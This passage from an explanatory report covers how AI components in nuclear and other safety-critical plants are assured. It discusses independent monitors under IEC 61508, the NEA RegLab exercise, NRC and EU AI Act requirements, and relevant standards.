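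IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety (safety that depends on equipment working correctly), already allows for the architectural approach. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains how it would apply. Engineers must establish sufficient independence between the AI component and its monitor, and analyse both shared causes of failure and failures that spread from one to the other. They can then treat the AI component as unrelated to safety, but the monitor must meet the safety integrity level that the AI component would otherwise have needed.

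The high-temperature trip in the invented plant could fill this role, because it stops the pump whatever caused the bearing to overheat. Suppose the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, and errors by the pump model lead to two demands a year. The trip would then fail to stop the pump about once in 500 years. If the model's errors led to five times as many demands, the trip would fail about once in 100 years. Engineers still need a rough limit on the number of demands, but they can count those in service, and they can test the trip by established methods. The trip doesn't protect against harm that doesn't heat the bearing, such as the leak downstream.

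The case for the architectural approach is stronger wherever a simple device can prevent the harm. Monitors whose performance has been measured are more useful where no such device exists, provided the plant can tolerate the errors they miss.

### The Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise

Participants in the NEA's rehearsal of approving an AI anomaly detector faced the same choice. The exercise was the first cycle of the agency's International Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab). According to Nuclear News, participants first agreed on a problem statement. They then wrote a use case and mock documents justifying the application's safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, and examined them at two workshops.

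The most demanding question was whether a plant could use the AI's output to justify running closer to its operating limits. For such decisions, participants wanted the different barriers described earlier. One option was to use the AI as a secondary analysis to supplement conventional methods, which would still be the basis of the safety argument.

Participants saw potential for wider safety margins, earlier detection and lower costs. They wanted the data to be independently verified and a record that lets auditors trace it. They also suggested that the industry's long study of how operators make decisions could help set expectations for AI. Live access to plant data could help regulators too, but participants worried that it might shift legal responsibility or change what regulators expect.

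The application was hypothetical, so the exercise produced no detection rate or false alarm rate. Participants concluded that technical justification is still difficult. They recommended setting up a group to develop guidance on explanations, uncertainty, validation and safe operating limits for AI, which suggests that a plant applying today would have to work out much of this with its regulator.

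### What the rules require in late 2026

In the United States, plants must work mainly within rules written without AI in mind. The NRC assessed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with them. In an October 2024 report, it found the framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification or further guidance. On its web page about the subject, last reviewed in November 2026, the NRC now calls the technology "super intelligence" but still presents this finding as the basis for future work.

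Nuclear Engineering International reported that an analysis by the Southwest Research Institute identified 71 guides with potential gaps. The largest group concerned periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides often imply that a person does the work. Most of the regulations themselves require an action without specifying who performs it, but the rules on modelling emergency core cooling and fracture toughness call for physics-based models, so a learned model could not simply replace them. The institute also wanted fail-safe designs to identify unfamiliar inputs and anomalous outputs, and to stop errors from spreading.

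The EU AI Act contains specific monitoring duties for high-risk systems, but these do not apply yet. High-risk systems include those used as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Suppliers will have to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Organisations that use the system will have to monitor it according to the supplier's instructions, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

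Standards are not binding by themselves, but a regulator or a contract can require them. Adelard's March 2026 review lists ISO/IEC 5469:2024, on functional safety and AI, and ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which covers only road vehicles. ISO/IEC 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information and methods rather than requirements that a product can meet. For nuclear software, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest starting with existing standards such as IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2.

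Adelard doubts that complying with development standards would provide as much assurance for AI as it does for conventional software. These standards work by preventing faults or removing them at each stage of development, which is unlikely to be possible for most learned models. A plant operator buying a monitored AI component should therefore ask not only for a certificate but also for the test records, the fault types left out of training and the dangerous errors the monitor missed.
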